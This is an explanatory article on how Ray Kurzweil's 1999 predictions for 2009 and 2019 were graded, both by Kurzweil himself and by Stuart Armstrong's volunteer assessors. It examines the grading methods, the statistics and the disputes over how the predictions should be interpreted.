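# Stuart Armstrong's crowdsourced grading of Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions

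## Kurzweil's 1999 predictions and the grades he gave himself, 1999 to 2012

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer whose book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) makes predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. After 2009, he graded his own predictions for that year and rated 86% of them correct or nearly correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later had volunteers grade the book's chapter on 2009, and about 42% of their grades were true or weakly true. Armstrong ran a second round for the 2019 predictions, which received much lower grades.

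Kurzweil was an engineer before he turned to prediction. He invented the first optical scanner that could read any typeface, used it to build a reading machine for the blind, and later developed commercial speech recognition. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, outlines this career in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). The same interests recur throughout the book. Its chapter on 2009 covers computers, education, disability, communication, business, politics, the arts, warfare, health and philosophy. Kurzweil writes it in the present tense, as though reporting from 2009, and adds conversations with Molly, a fictional young woman who lives in whichever year he is describing.

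### From exponential curves to everyday life

Kurzweil based the dated chapters on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, a 148-page review of his own record, defines it as the thesis that the capacity of information technology and its performance for the price follow predictable exponential paths, multiplying by the same factor in every equal period. His example is an iPhone twice as good as the model of two years before at half the price, which is a fourfold gain in performance for the price, or a doubling each year. Ten such doublings multiply the starting value by 1,024, and he describes the electronics of 2009 as about a thousand times more capable than what the same money bought in 1999. For computation he claims even faster, "doubly exponential" growth, in which the doubling time itself shrinks, and he traces that curve back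 to the US census of 1890.

No single technology improves like this forever. Kurzweil says each one follows an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end, and the flattening pushes researchers to look for a replacement. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, they moved to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He counts Moore's law, by which the number of components that fit on a chip doubles every two years, as the fifth such stage, and he expects three-dimensional chips to come next. Engineers also use each generation of machines to design the next, which makes the process self-reinforcing. He limits the law to information technologies, so it doesn't cover razors that go from one blade to two to four.

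Kurzweil began collecting these data some thirty years before the 2010 review, to time his own products, having concluded that most inventions fail because they arrive too early or too late. For that purpose a curve and a guess about one product may be enough. The chapter on 2009 asks for a good deal more. The curve gives the computing power that a certain sum will buy in 2009, Kurzweil then works out what devices such power makes feasible, and finally he supposes that people, schools and companies will have taken them up. Only the first of these steps follows from the law. He says himself that nobody can predict which company, project or technical standard will win, and the habits of schoolchildren and office workers are surely no easier. (The programmer Dan Luu later attacked the exponential method itself.)

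The predictions range from measurable to very loose. "A $1,000 personal computer can perform about a trillion calculations per second" can be checked against a price list, although even here Kurzweil's grade of "correct" relies on the peak speed of a graphics card costing about $500. Whether "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" is true depends on what counts as a portable computer. "Household robots have emerged, but are not yet fully accepted" would fit many different years. "Cables are disappearing" has no threshold, and Kurzweil marked it correct, noting that he had not said they had fully disappeared.

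### 102 of 108, then 127 of 147

In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future, listed seven of the predictions for 2009 that he thought had failed. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions, not seven, and sent a tally, which IEEE Spectrum printed. His full review, dated October 2010, covers 147 predictions.

| Kurzweil's grade | January 2010 | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
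| Entirely correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| Wrong | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |
| Entirely or essentially correct | 102 (94.4%) | 127 (86%) |

In January he described two of the three failures as about ten years off and the third as "just wrong" and tongue in cheek anyway. The October failures fit that description: the claims that people create most text by speaking and that cars steer themselves on intelligent highways, and a joke about a company, meaning Microsoft, passing a trillion dollars in market value.

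The total could differ between January and October, even though the book had not changed, because the book is continuous prose and many of its sentences hold several claims that can be counted together or separately. Kurzweil splits one sentence about privacy into two predictions, and gives himself a point for the government's access to personal files and another for the popularity of encryption that results from it. Elsewhere he gives a whole paragraph a single grade of "partially correct", though it covers intelligent assistants that converse, solve problems and serve as a primary interface, a poll on users' preference for female personalities, and a boom in jobs for personality designers. He also grades the claim that most text comes from speech recognition "partially correct" under computers, but grades nearly the same claim "wrong" under education.

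Dividing the predictions more finely did not improve Kurzweil's results. The October list has 39 more entries than the January one but only 25 more successes, and the number of partially correct predictions rose from 3 to 17. Armstrong later divided the chapter into 172 statements.

It is also unclear whether some passages are predictions or scene-setting. In the main text, Kurzweil suggests only that drugs which cut off a tumour's blood supply would help to reduce cancer. His fictional interviewer, speaking from the future, then tells him that such treatments have ended most forms of cancer as a major killer, and Kurzweil replies that he had not been willing to predict that. Rennie calls this "having it both ways".

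The label "essentially correct" needs more scrutiny than the others, because counting those predictions as correct raises the October score from 78% to 86%. In January it meant that a prediction would come true within a few years. In October Kurzweil wrote of the next year or couple of years, and in a March 2012 reply to a critic, partly reproduced in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), he specified 2010 or 2011. He defends this grace period by saying that he made his predictions by decade, not by year. He adds that his opponents expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries, or forever, rather than by two years. He gives the example of his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. If one passes in 2033, Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil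 thinks his own picture of the future will have been the right one.

Kurzweil's allowance for predictions that came true in 2010 or 2011 has some merit, since a forecaster who says 2009 for something that arrives in 2011 has understood more than one who says it will never arrive. But he did not keep to that limit. He had predicted supercomputers capable of 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion calculations per second), his estimate for the human brain, and the fastest machine of late 2010 ran at roughly an eighth of that speed. When Daniel Lyons of *Newsweek* called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", Kurzweil replied that IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine that would begin operation in 2012. Foresight Institute published the reply as *kurzweil responds to newsweek*. An eightfold gap is three doublings, which would take a few years on his curves, but 2012 is still outside the window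 he had allowed.

Kurzweil also grades one prediction essentially correct although his own count falls short of the number he predicted. He had predicted that the average household would have more than a hundred computers, most of them in appliances and built-in communication systems. The market research he cites found about 30. He adds about three dozen for the car, for a total of about 66, and justifies the grade by saying that households with more equipment or a luxury car come near a hundred.

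### Clothing and keyboards

Two predictions that Kurzweil marked "correct" drew particular disbelief. One was that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as wristwatches, rings and earrings.

Kurzweil starts from the 1990s, when people carried heavy portable computers under the arm. He argues that "personal computer" should cover more than what shops sell under that name, since an iPod or a smartphone is a computer and serves one person. People now carry these devices in shirt pockets or attach them to belt loops and sleeves. He also notes that he wrote "commonly", which is much weaker than "always", and cites a market research firm's count of about 500 million processors going into wearable products in 2009.

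The argument about categories is a good one, because nobody writing in the 1990s could have used the product names of 2009. But Kurzweil's case is weak on the word "embedded". A phone in a pocket is not embedded in the shirt, and one of his examples, a jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets, only shows that people carried gadgets. He does cite real cases of embedding, such as a running shoe with a microprocessor in its sole and health monitors woven into underwear, but he does not show that many people wore them. Apart from hearing aids, few items on his list were both embedded and common.

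Rennie is willing to count phones, music players and even credit cards with chips as computers, and as ornaments too. He objects to the book's next claim, that people "typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", joined in a network. He asks how many people carry a dozen, and how many of those devices communicate with one another, apart from a phone and its earpiece. Kurzweil graded the prediction essentially correct. He reaches "close to a dozen" by assuming the typical person is at a desk, counting the printer, and noting that some devices contain more than one computer. The word "around" partly justifies including the devices at the desk.

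The grade for the keyboard prediction depends on which devices it covers. An observer whom Kurzweil does not name had called it false, evidently thinking of laptops. Kurzweil replies that the full passage is about devices that make phone calls, reach the Web, monitor the body and give directions. He therefore counts music players, cameras, phones, tablets and game players, finds that most of them lack an alphanumeric keyboard, and marks the prediction correct. But the ordinary camera or music player of 2009 did few of the things in that passage, so the passage does not describe many of the devices he counts. Smartphones fit it far better, though whether they lack keyboards depends on whether a touchscreen keyboard counts as one.

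He also uses the term inconsistently. To support the first prediction on his list, that "individuals primarily use portable computers", he counts only laptops as portable, citing worldwide sales of 38.6 million laptops and 38.5 million desktops in the third quarter of 2008. The wider sense would support both predictions, so he gains nothing by the switch, but a reader who counts only laptops throughout would have to pass this prediction and fail the other.

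### The critics and their lists

Lists of Kurzweil's misses were circulating before the end of 2009. *Disappointment in the Future*, a 2009 blog post, shares a list that a member of the ImmInst forum had compiled from the book, with the comment that it was "not looking good". Anissimov's list of seven misses followed in January 2010. Rennie notes that Anissimov seemed to admire Kurzweil but thought that futurists should answer for their statements and that Kurzweil would be wise to admit some errors.

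Rennie complains that most of the predictions have "so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable", while the clearest successes often lack originality. One example is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. If it meant only that small devices would take over much of what computers did, that was already happening when he spoke, since BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002. Kurzweil also called three-dimensional chips "commonly used", but Rennie cites a 2008 market survey that expected them to reach only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. This is Rennie's strongest factual point, because it is hard to answer by stretching the meaning of a word.

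In March 2012, Alex Knapp reviewed twelve of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 in *Forbes*, under a headline that the predictions "Were Mostly Inaccurate". As quoted in The New Atlantis, he judged the prediction that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion "Wrong in every way", since the technology bubble burst soon afterwards and a decade of stagnation followed. Kurzweil had marked a closely related prediction correct, citing his qualifier about "occasional corrections" and figures showing that American output, after inflation, grew every year from 1999 except 2009 and rose 21% overall. Output per head rose about 10%, which is growth but hardly the "prosperity" he had also predicted.

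In his answer to Knapp, Kurzweil defended some grades well and others badly. He reasonably objected that Knapp had reduced bioengineering to gene therapy and overlooked stem cell treatment for damaged hearts. He also cited the video game *Guitar Hero* as evidence that people now play music with computer accompanists. He still counted his prediction about self-driving cars as wrong because the technology was experimental, even though Google's cars had by then covered more than 200,000 miles.

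Kurzweil's main complaint about all these critics was that they selected which predictions to judge, and the arithmetic supports him. By his own October count, 32 of the 147 predictions were not entirely correct. A hostile critic could pick twelve of those, as many as Knapp listed, without disputing any of Kurzweil's grades, and the list would show nothing about the other 135. Kurzweil did go through the whole chapter, which none of these critics attempted. But he also decided where one prediction ended and the next began, what the words meant and how late was too late, while his reputation as a forecaster depended on the answers. In at least one case he also relied on his own company's evidence. For the prediction that studies would show children reading better when they see and hear a text together, he cites studies by Kurzweil Educational Systems, which he founded. The New Atlantis observed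 that when he cited the review against Knapp as "detailed and carefully researched", he did not mention that he had written it. A score that both sides could accept would need the full list of claims, or a random sample of it, and graders with no stake in the result.

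## Volunteers grade the predictions for 2009, 2012 to 2014

### Ten paragraphs and one judge

Armstrong began in 2012 by randomly choosing ten of the 63 paragraphs of predictions in Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 and grading them himself as true, weakly true, weakly false or false. He judged the predictions as literally worded and gave no credit for near misses. But he accepted anything that had come true by the end of 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of the predictions into a ten-year format.

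Armstrong judged five of the ten paragraphs true to some extent. He rated one, about people speaking to computers to make purchases and look things up, weakly true because it resembled Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Another, about computer-controlled braces that let paraplegics walk, counted as true only because of the two extra years. He judged four paragraphs false to some extent, including the prediction that people would create most text by dictation. He could not classify the tenth, about an underclass that is stable in size and politically quiet. The underclass existed, but it grew or shrank depending on how he measured it, and he saw no way to check whether it was politically quiet.

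Armstrong then estimated p, the share of the whole chapter that had come true. He began with a uniform prior, which means that before looking at any grades he treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule then weights each value by how probable it makes the grades he gave. Five successes and four failures have a probability proportional to p⁵(1 − p)⁴. A tenth success would multiply this by p and a tenth failure by 1 − p, and for the unclear paragraph he gave the two equal weight:

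p⁵(1 − p)⁴ × (p + (1 − p)) = p⁵(1 − p)⁴

The added factor equals 1, so the result is the same as for the nine paragraphs without the unclear one. The curve has a mean of (5 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 6/11, or about 54.5%. Armstrong considered this excellent for a decade that included the attacks of September 2001 and a deep recession.

Kurzweil's figure of 86% lies at the 99th percentile of this curve. Armstrong tried to make it more plausible by changing three of his own ten grades, one at a time. When he counted a doubtful paragraph about virtual reality as true, 86% moved to the 96th percentile. Counting the underclass paragraph as true as well moved it to the 94th, and changing a third paragraph from false to true moved it to the 81st.

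A sample of ten leaves Kurzweil's accuracy uncertain, with 95% of the probability on the original curve between about 26% and 81%. That range accounts only for sampling error and takes Armstrong's grades as given, but other readers disagreed with them. One, who graded the same ten paragraphs before looking at Armstrong's verdicts, put Kurzweil's score at 10 to 20%. This reader passed a paragraph only if every part was basically right, while Armstrong would call it weakly true if most of it was. Another reader gave Kurzweil four out of ten and thought that generous, whereas Armstrong believed he was being too harsh, if anything. Armstrong and the first reader were both careful and still differed by some 40 points, so a larger sample graded by Armstrong alone would not have resolved much of the uncertainty.

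### 172 statements and nine assessors

For the full exercise, Armstrong split the chapter into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and on Reddit's futurology board. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine did. He published the method and results in January 2013 in two posts, both headed *Assessing Kurzweil*.

Each assessor received the numbers 1 to 172 in a different random order and worked down the list for as long as they liked. Olivia Schaefer graded all 172 statements, and the least active assessor graded ten. Because the order was random, someone who stopped after ten statements had graded a random ten rather than ten they had picked. According to the instructions, keeping to the order would make the experiment "statistically significant", but that term is not quite accurate. The assessors departed from their lists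 only three times, apparently by accident.

The volunteers used a five-point scale: 1 for true, 2 for weakly true, 3 for cannot decide, 4 for weakly false and 5 for false. Armstrong kept the grace period, which ran to 2011. A reader of his trial had objected that when everyone expects a technology eventually, getting the date right is the only impressive part of a ten-year prediction. That is a fair point about how much credit Kurzweil deserves. But Kurzweil had claimed the same grace period for himself, so it can't explain why the assessors judged his predictions less accurate than he did.

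Armstrong printed his seven instructions in the methods post of *Assessing Kurzweil*. The most demanding was that someone who believed a prediction in 1999 should have been able to use it to gain an advantage over someone who did not. A brilliant remark that nobody could have understood at the time received no credit.

Assessors also had to interpret ambiguous words like "many" or "routinely" as they would have in 1999, and give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt. Armstrong's example of ambiguity was an invented prophecy, "Two mighty towers will fall". Its meaning seems plain to anyone reading it after September 2001, but before then it could have referred to two institutions, or to a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*. The danger is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been obvious once it is known.

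To guard against the same bias, assessors could not mark a statement down for being trivial, since it may not have seemed trivial in 1999. This rule favoured Kurzweil, because a statement such as "Computers will get faster" would count as true. Assessors also had to grade each statement separately, using the surrounding statements only for context.

### 531 assessments

The nine assessors produced 531 assessments, or about three for each statement. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, give the counts:

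| Grade | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |

Volunteers graded predictions true or weakly true in 228 assessments, or 42.9% of the total. Armstrong reports 42%, which is the sum of the rounded shares. Volunteers chose false or weakly false in 245 assessments, or 46%. Excluding undecided grades, 48% of the assessments were true or weakly true.

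Even the most generous count, which treats every grade except an outright "false" as a success, gives a score of 68%, compared with the 86% Kurzweil gave himself. He called 78% of his predictions entirely correct and 2% wrong, while the assessors marked 27% true and 32% false.

Schaefer supplied almost a third of the assessments, so her judgement could have dominated the total. Armstrong therefore calculated the percentages for each of the nine assessors and averaged them, which gave the person who graded ten statements the same weight as the person who graded 172. This changed the results by only about one percentage point.

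A parallel group graded the predictions much more harshly. Malo Bourgon had set up the same task on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works. About five people graded 171 of the statements, and one statement, about animated personalities, went missing. They added 33 second opinions, for a total of 204 assessments. They rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false, with 41% in the lowest category, false.

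Armstrong and colleagues treat the Youtopia figures as less rigorous because that group worked without randomisation or blinding. Its members chose which statements to grade and entered any second opinion in a column beside the first, so they could apparently see one another's answers. The missing random order matters less than it seems, however. The group covered practically the whole list, so its members can't have lowered the score by picking weak statements. The difference of some 13 points must come mainly from the people and their instructions. They did not receive the rule about ignoring neighbouring statements, for example, and someone who has just rejected one sentence may well carry the verdict over to the next. Whatever the cause, a second group of volunteers moved the score by more than any reweighting of the first did. (Armstrong measured the agreement between assessors more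 closely in the 2019 round.)

### Objections to the method

Readers of the forum raised several objections, some before the grading began. One was that the assessors knew whose predictions they were grading. Armstrong had announced that he would not hide the author, because people who follow technology would recognise Kurzweil's predictions anyway. Several readers replied that they barely knew the predictions. One suggested hiring people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and discarding the answers of anyone who knew Kurzweil well. Armstrong also had a better argument, that assessors would come across Kurzweil's name as soon as they searched for evidence.

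That makes full blinding impractical, but graders could still be biased. One person who offered to grade ten statements said in advance that he thought Kurzweil's later book, *The Singularity Is Near*, was completely wrong-headed, and Armstrong accepted the offer. Another reader didn't take part because of a mildly negative view of Kurzweil's predictions. Recruiting from a futurology board presumably brought in some admirers too, so it is hard to tell the direction of the bias.

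The way Armstrong divided the text also affected the score. Kurzweil wrote "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", followed by "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." In Armstrong's trial, the whole passage was treated as one paragraph and graded false. In the full exercise it was split into two statements, and one assessor marked the first false and the second true, while complaining that the second was only trivially true. This changed the passage's score from zero out of one to one out of two.

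Another reader defended the split because a sentence of the form "A, though B" asserts both A and B, and either can be false without the other. This is logically correct, but the remark about local roads mostly limits the claim about long-distance ones, and few people in 1999 would have learned anything from it alone. Counting such a remark separately can help a forecaster, but splitting can also hurt one. If three statements depend on a fourth that fails, an assessor records four failures where Kurzweil might count one. Nobody worked out which effect was larger across the 172 statements. With the split, an assessor no longer has to decide how much of a mixed paragraph must be right, which Armstrong and his strictest reader had disagreed about.

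The score is also harder to interpret when predictions depend on one another. A forecaster could turn the continuation of Moore's law into separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software, which would probably all succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, as one reader put it, someone could make 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes. This dependence does little harm when measuring how much of this chapter came true, because the assessors sampled from a fixed list. It matters a great deal when using the score to predict how Kurzweil's next book will do. For that purpose, 172 statements that rest on a few underlying trends amount to far fewer than 172 separate tests, so the 42% is weaker evidence than it would be if the statements were independent.

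The assessors may also have had their facts wrong. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought this was the strongest reply Kurzweil could make, because people tend not to know how widely the newest products have spread. In the trial, the reader who scored Kurzweil at 10 to 20% was about to fail the paragraph on walking machines until Armstrong shared a link showing that they existed. The commenter added that Kurzweil, in turn, might overestimate how widespread new technologies are. He suggested showing the assessors Kurzweil's arguments and counting how many grades changed.

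Armstrong had expected factual errors to be a minor problem, since most of the work was deciding what a word like "ubiquitous" meant. Definitions can cause disagreement even when the facts are clear. Kurzweil counted each core of a multi-core processor as a computer, so an assessor who counts a whole phone as one computer will disagree with him. Only about a quarter of the assessments came with reasons, and Armstrong did not publish those reasons because the assessors had not written them for the public. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published grades which ones rest on a mistake.

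A reader of the trial proposed a control that Armstrong's study did not include. The reader suggested reversing some statements, so that "technology X will be ubiquitous" became "technology X will not be ubiquitous", and showing each person only one version. If the graders were perfectly consistent, the shares accepting the two versions should add up to 100%. The reader expected a higher total, as in experiments with horoscopes, where people accept almost any description of themselves. Armstrong's instructions might instead have pushed the total below 100%, since assessors who give no benefit of the doubt can reject both versions of a vague claim. The total would have shown how far the 42% reflects the graders' habits.

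### Trusting the model over the judgement

The 2014 paper uses the 2009 grades as one of five case studies of famous AI predictions. Armstrong and colleagues call 42% impressive, but admit that this depends on how specific and surprising the predictions were in 1999, which is hard to judge afterwards. On a "subjective overview", they find many of them quite specific, such as the prediction that people would harvest unused computing power on the Internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. They think some predictions failed because they were so specific.

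The 531 assessments can't confirm this, because Armstrong had told the assessors to ignore how difficult a prediction was. When a reader asked him what score chance would produce, he answered that the predictions were too varied and ambiguous for a decent estimate. One person remembered reading the book in high school when it came out and marking in the margins which predictions seemed believable. A few dozen copies marked like this would have been a better guide to what was surprising in 1999 than anybody's impression fourteen years later. One assessor warned against using the percentage to decide how far to trust Kurzweil, and thought it suitable only for comparison with Kurzweil's self-assessment. "Impressive" may be a reasonable verdict, but it rests on the unaided judgement of three experts, and the paper it appears in is about how unreliable such judgement is.

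They advise paying more attention to Kurzweil's model than to his judgement. By the model they mean the claim that computing improves exponentially, not the full law of accelerating returns, which in the book also covers the evolution of life. They tested both versions by imagining small changes to history. A meteor impact could have delayed evolution by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have set back European technology, so a law that fixes the pace of both is "almost certainly in error". The narrower claim holds up much better, because it is hard to think of a recent history in which industrial civilisation continued but computers did not improve exponentially. They read the 42% as support for this narrower claim and for Kurzweil's ability to see how the trends would affect the world. They argue that his self-assessment suggests he makes poor use of feedback.

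The grades don't separate the model from the judgement, since almost every statement depends on both. Comparing them would require sorting the 172 statements into those that follow from the exponential curves and those that need a further guess, then seeing which group did better, but Armstrong and colleagues give only the totals. A commenter who had graded the earlier predictions himself recalled in 2020 that Kurzweil had overestimated change in hardware and biology and done much better on software. If he was right, this is some evidence against the advice, since the curves are mainly about hardware. It wouldn't refute the advice, because a forecaster can correctly predict how much computing a dollar buys while being wrong about what chips are made of.

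The argument from feedback is stronger, because the volunteers' 42% is so far below Kurzweil's own 86%. But that gap concerns how he judges his old predictions, and he had a reputation to defend. He could grade them generously and still correct his next forecast.

The paper also draws on broader evidence against expert judgement, including Armstrong and Sotala's earlier finding that experts' predicted dates for human-level AI look no different from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a mistake in how they had built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and both men agreed. The error doesn't affect the 531 assessments, but it removes one of the paper's reasons for distrusting what experts say about AI.

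## Volunteers grade the predictions for 2019, and how those look now

Early in 2020, a reader suggested in a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* that someone could now grade the predictions for 2019 too. Armstrong posted a call for volunteers on LessWrong on 2 April. He split Kurzweil's chapter on 2019 into 105 statements and sent each volunteer the whole list in random order, with the same five-point scale as before. Forty-six people signed up with valid email addresses and 34 of them returned grades, a higher rate than in 2013, when nine out of 18 did.

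Armstrong published the results on 6 May in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). Twenty-four assessors graded all 105 statements and the other ten averaged about 56 each, for a total of 3,078 assessments. Each statement received about 29 assessments, compared with three in the 2013 round. Four assessors left gaps instead of working down their lists, which could distort the score if they skipped the statements they found hardest. Armstrong recalculated the results without these four, and they were the same to two significant figures.

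| Grade | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50–52% |

For the 2019 predictions, 24% of the assessments were true or weakly true, compared with 42% in 2013, and about two thirds were false or weakly false. Armstrong showed the distribution as a chart. One reader's comment listed "false" at 50%, while Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, a June 2020 news item, listed it at 52%. Their other four figures match. Armstrong wrote that more than half were "strongly wrong", which fits 52% better.

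The reader who listed the values had first looked at the 2009 chart and written down a forecast that 15–20% of the 2019 predictions would be graded true and 35–45% false. The reader expected Kurzweil to do worse than he had for 2009, but was still too optimistic. The reader had also expected the whole distribution to shift towards "false", with "weakly false" growing to 20–25%, but the three middle grades hardly changed, while "true" fell by 15 points and "false" rose by 18 to 20.

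### How far the assessors agreed

Armstrong measured how much the assessors agreed on each statement by the standard deviation of its grades, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean grade. The standard deviation is 0 if everyone gives the same grade. If half the assessors choose 1 and half choose 5, the mean is 3, every grade is two points from it, and the standard deviation is 2, the maximum. If all five grades are equally common, the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4.

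The standard deviation averaged 0.97 across the 105 statements, which Armstrong called a medium tendency to agree. A statement would score 1 if half its assessors chose "false" and half "cannot decide". Based on the shares in the table, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of all the 2019 grades together is about 2.1. The variance within a single statement averages at least 0.97², or 0.94. So at least 44% of the variation in the grades came from assessors disagreeing about the same statement, and the rest came from differences between statements.

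One person's grade is therefore a poor guide, but the mean of 29 grades is much steadier. With a standard deviation of 0.97, the typical chance error in that mean is 0.97/√29, or about 0.2 points, compared with nearly 0.6 for three assessors. Adding assessors does not reduce a bias that they all share.

The assessors were unanimous on five statements, rating each one false. All five concern virtual presence and touch. Kurzweil predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn at the eyes, and that people could be fooled about whether someone was physically in the room. He also predicted an artificial environment for the sense of touch, "widely available and fully convincing". The remaining two predictions were that these technologies would be popular for medical examinations and sex, and that people would often prefer them even when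 a human partner was nearby. Neither could be true unless the technology existed, so this is closer to two failures than to five.

The unanimous grades also show that none of the 24 people who graded everything reversed the scale throughout. A reader had warned before the grading began that some volunteer would probably misremember it and give 5 for "true". Anyone who did that throughout would have given these five statements a 1.

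The best grade, a mean of 1.3, went to "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue." Armstrong defended this as less trivial than it looks, because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. He may be right, but the statement requires only that an old problem persist. In the chapter on 2009, Kurzweil had made the riskier claim that the underclass would be stable in size and politically quiet, which Armstrong had been unable to grade. The next best statement, with a mean of 1.4, deserves more credit. Kurzweil wrote that people would try to protect their privacy with almost unbreakable encryption, and that privacy would remain a major political issue because databases recorded practically every move people made.

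The most disputed statement was that computation is everywhere, "so a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". Its grades had a standard deviation of 1.7, more than an even spread would give, so many assessors must have chosen opposite ends of the scale. Armstrong suspected that they disagreed about what "everywhere" and "rarely" meant, or about whose issue it was. The instructions may have contributed, since they named no country, whereas the 2013 rules had set the United States as the default location. The volunteers were also grading in April 2020, when many schools had moved lessons online and not having a laptop was a serious problem for pupils.

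The next claim, that electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating memories, had a standard deviation of 1.6. Armstrong considered it simply false. Hard disks were still common in data centres in 2019, though someone who had owned only laptops with solid-state drives might well have thought the claim was true.

More than 46% of the assessors chose "cannot decide" for the statement that people now fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. A reader objected that this was a "blindingly obvious fact" long before 1999 and that Kurzweil had probably included it only to lead into the next sentences. Armstrong replied that he had extracted everything worded as a prediction, even if it was trivial. His instructions also told assessors to ignore triviality, so they should have marked an obvious fact as true, and Kurzweil seems to have lost some credit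 as a result.

Another reader ran a principal component analysis, a method that looks for a few factors behind a large set of scores. The strongest factor explained 14% of the variation, and the next three explained 11%, 9% and 8%. If the assessors had simply divided into admirers and sceptics, one factor would probably have dominated. The reader was not sure they had used the software correctly.

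### Different rules in 2013 and 2020

The share of Kurzweil's predictions graded correct at twenty years was a little over half the share at ten. This is only a rough comparison, because Armstrong changed the rules between the two rounds in several ways, some of which hurt Kurzweil's score and some of which helped it.

Losing the grace period hurt Kurzweil's score. The 2013 assessment accepted predictions for 2009 that came true as late as 2011, but in the 2020 assessment, predictions for 2019 had to be true in that year. Armstrong illustrated this with an invented prediction of a major pandemic in 2018, which assessors should mark false or weakly false because of its date, though they could mark it true or weakly true if it said "around 2018". Kurzweil says he predicted by decade, so he would presumably want all his dates read as approximate.

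Assessors also had to ignore the effects of COVID-19. One reader pointed out that Kurzweil's predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely had changed from false to true within months. Another reader would still have given him no credit, because he had described normal conditions and the lockdowns were an emergency. The rule makes sense if the aim is to judge how well Kurzweil understood technology. It also has little effect on the total, because two of the 105 statements are worth less than two percentage points.

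The two-year grace period probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the scores. Raising the later score from 24% to 42% would take about 19 more of the 105 statements coming true in 2020 or 2021, which is hard to believe even allowing for the pandemic's effects. Removing the grace period from the earlier result also leaves a gap. In Armstrong's own trial of ten paragraphs, one passed only because of the extra years. If the same was true of a tenth of the 2013 assessments, the score without a grace period would have been about 32%, still eight points above the later one, though one paragraph in ten is thin evidence for such a correction.

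The rules on wording were more favourable to Kurzweil in 2020, so on wording alone the 2019 predictions should have scored higher. *Assessing Kurzweil* had forbidden the benefit of the doubt and required that someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. Armstrong dropped the profit test in 2020 and asked assessors to use their intuitive reading of any ambiguous words. Under the 2013 rules, an assessor would have had little excuse for overlooking the word "fully" in the statement about rotating memories, yet the large standard deviation means that a good number of the 2020 assessors were lenient.

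A change of volunteers is harder to correct for. In 2013 the Youtopia group rated only 30% of the predictions for 2009 true or weakly true, six points more than the 2019 predictions received. The decline is therefore much smaller when the 2020 round is compared with that group instead of Armstrong's nine assessors. Still, the Youtopia volunteers chose "false" for 41% of their grades, against at least 50% in 2020. Armstrong could have measured the effect by mixing a few dozen statements about 2009 into the 2020 lists, so that the same people graded both chapters under the same rules.

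The decline is probably real, but it could be anywhere from a few points to nearly twenty. The evidence that forecasts in general get worse the further ahead they look is weaker, because the two chapters differ in subject as well as date. The chapter on 2019 relies heavily on virtual reality, which Armstrong called a perennial disappointment. A forecaster less interested in virtual reality might have lost far fewer points over the same twenty years.

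### Ten years late, or half as fast

Some readers thought that Kurzweil had described the right future but expected it too soon. Armstrong mentioned a suggestion that the predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. When a reader asked whether anyone had established this, Armstrong linked to a forum discussion, but the link no longer works. A Slashdot user who revisited the list in 2020 found that some predictions had still not come true, such as the claim that most routine purchases and reservations would take place between a person and a virtual personality. Little evidence therefore supports the suggestion, though it can be clearly tested.

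Kurzweil's predictions may come true a constant ten years late, so that a prediction for year T comes true in T + 10. Or change may happen at half the speed he expected, so that the prediction comes true in 1999 + 2(T − 1999). Both formulas give 2019 for the 2009 predictions, so those predictions can't show which formula fits better. For the 2019 predictions, the formulas give 2029 and 2039. Human-level AI, which Kurzweil expects by 2029, would come in 2039 or 2059. A reader gave the constant delay a probability of about 15% and the half-speed version about 25%, which leaves 60% for neither. Armstrong added 2029 and 2039 to his post as times to check the predictions again, but he expected no consistent pattern, only "some predictions right, some premature, some wrong".

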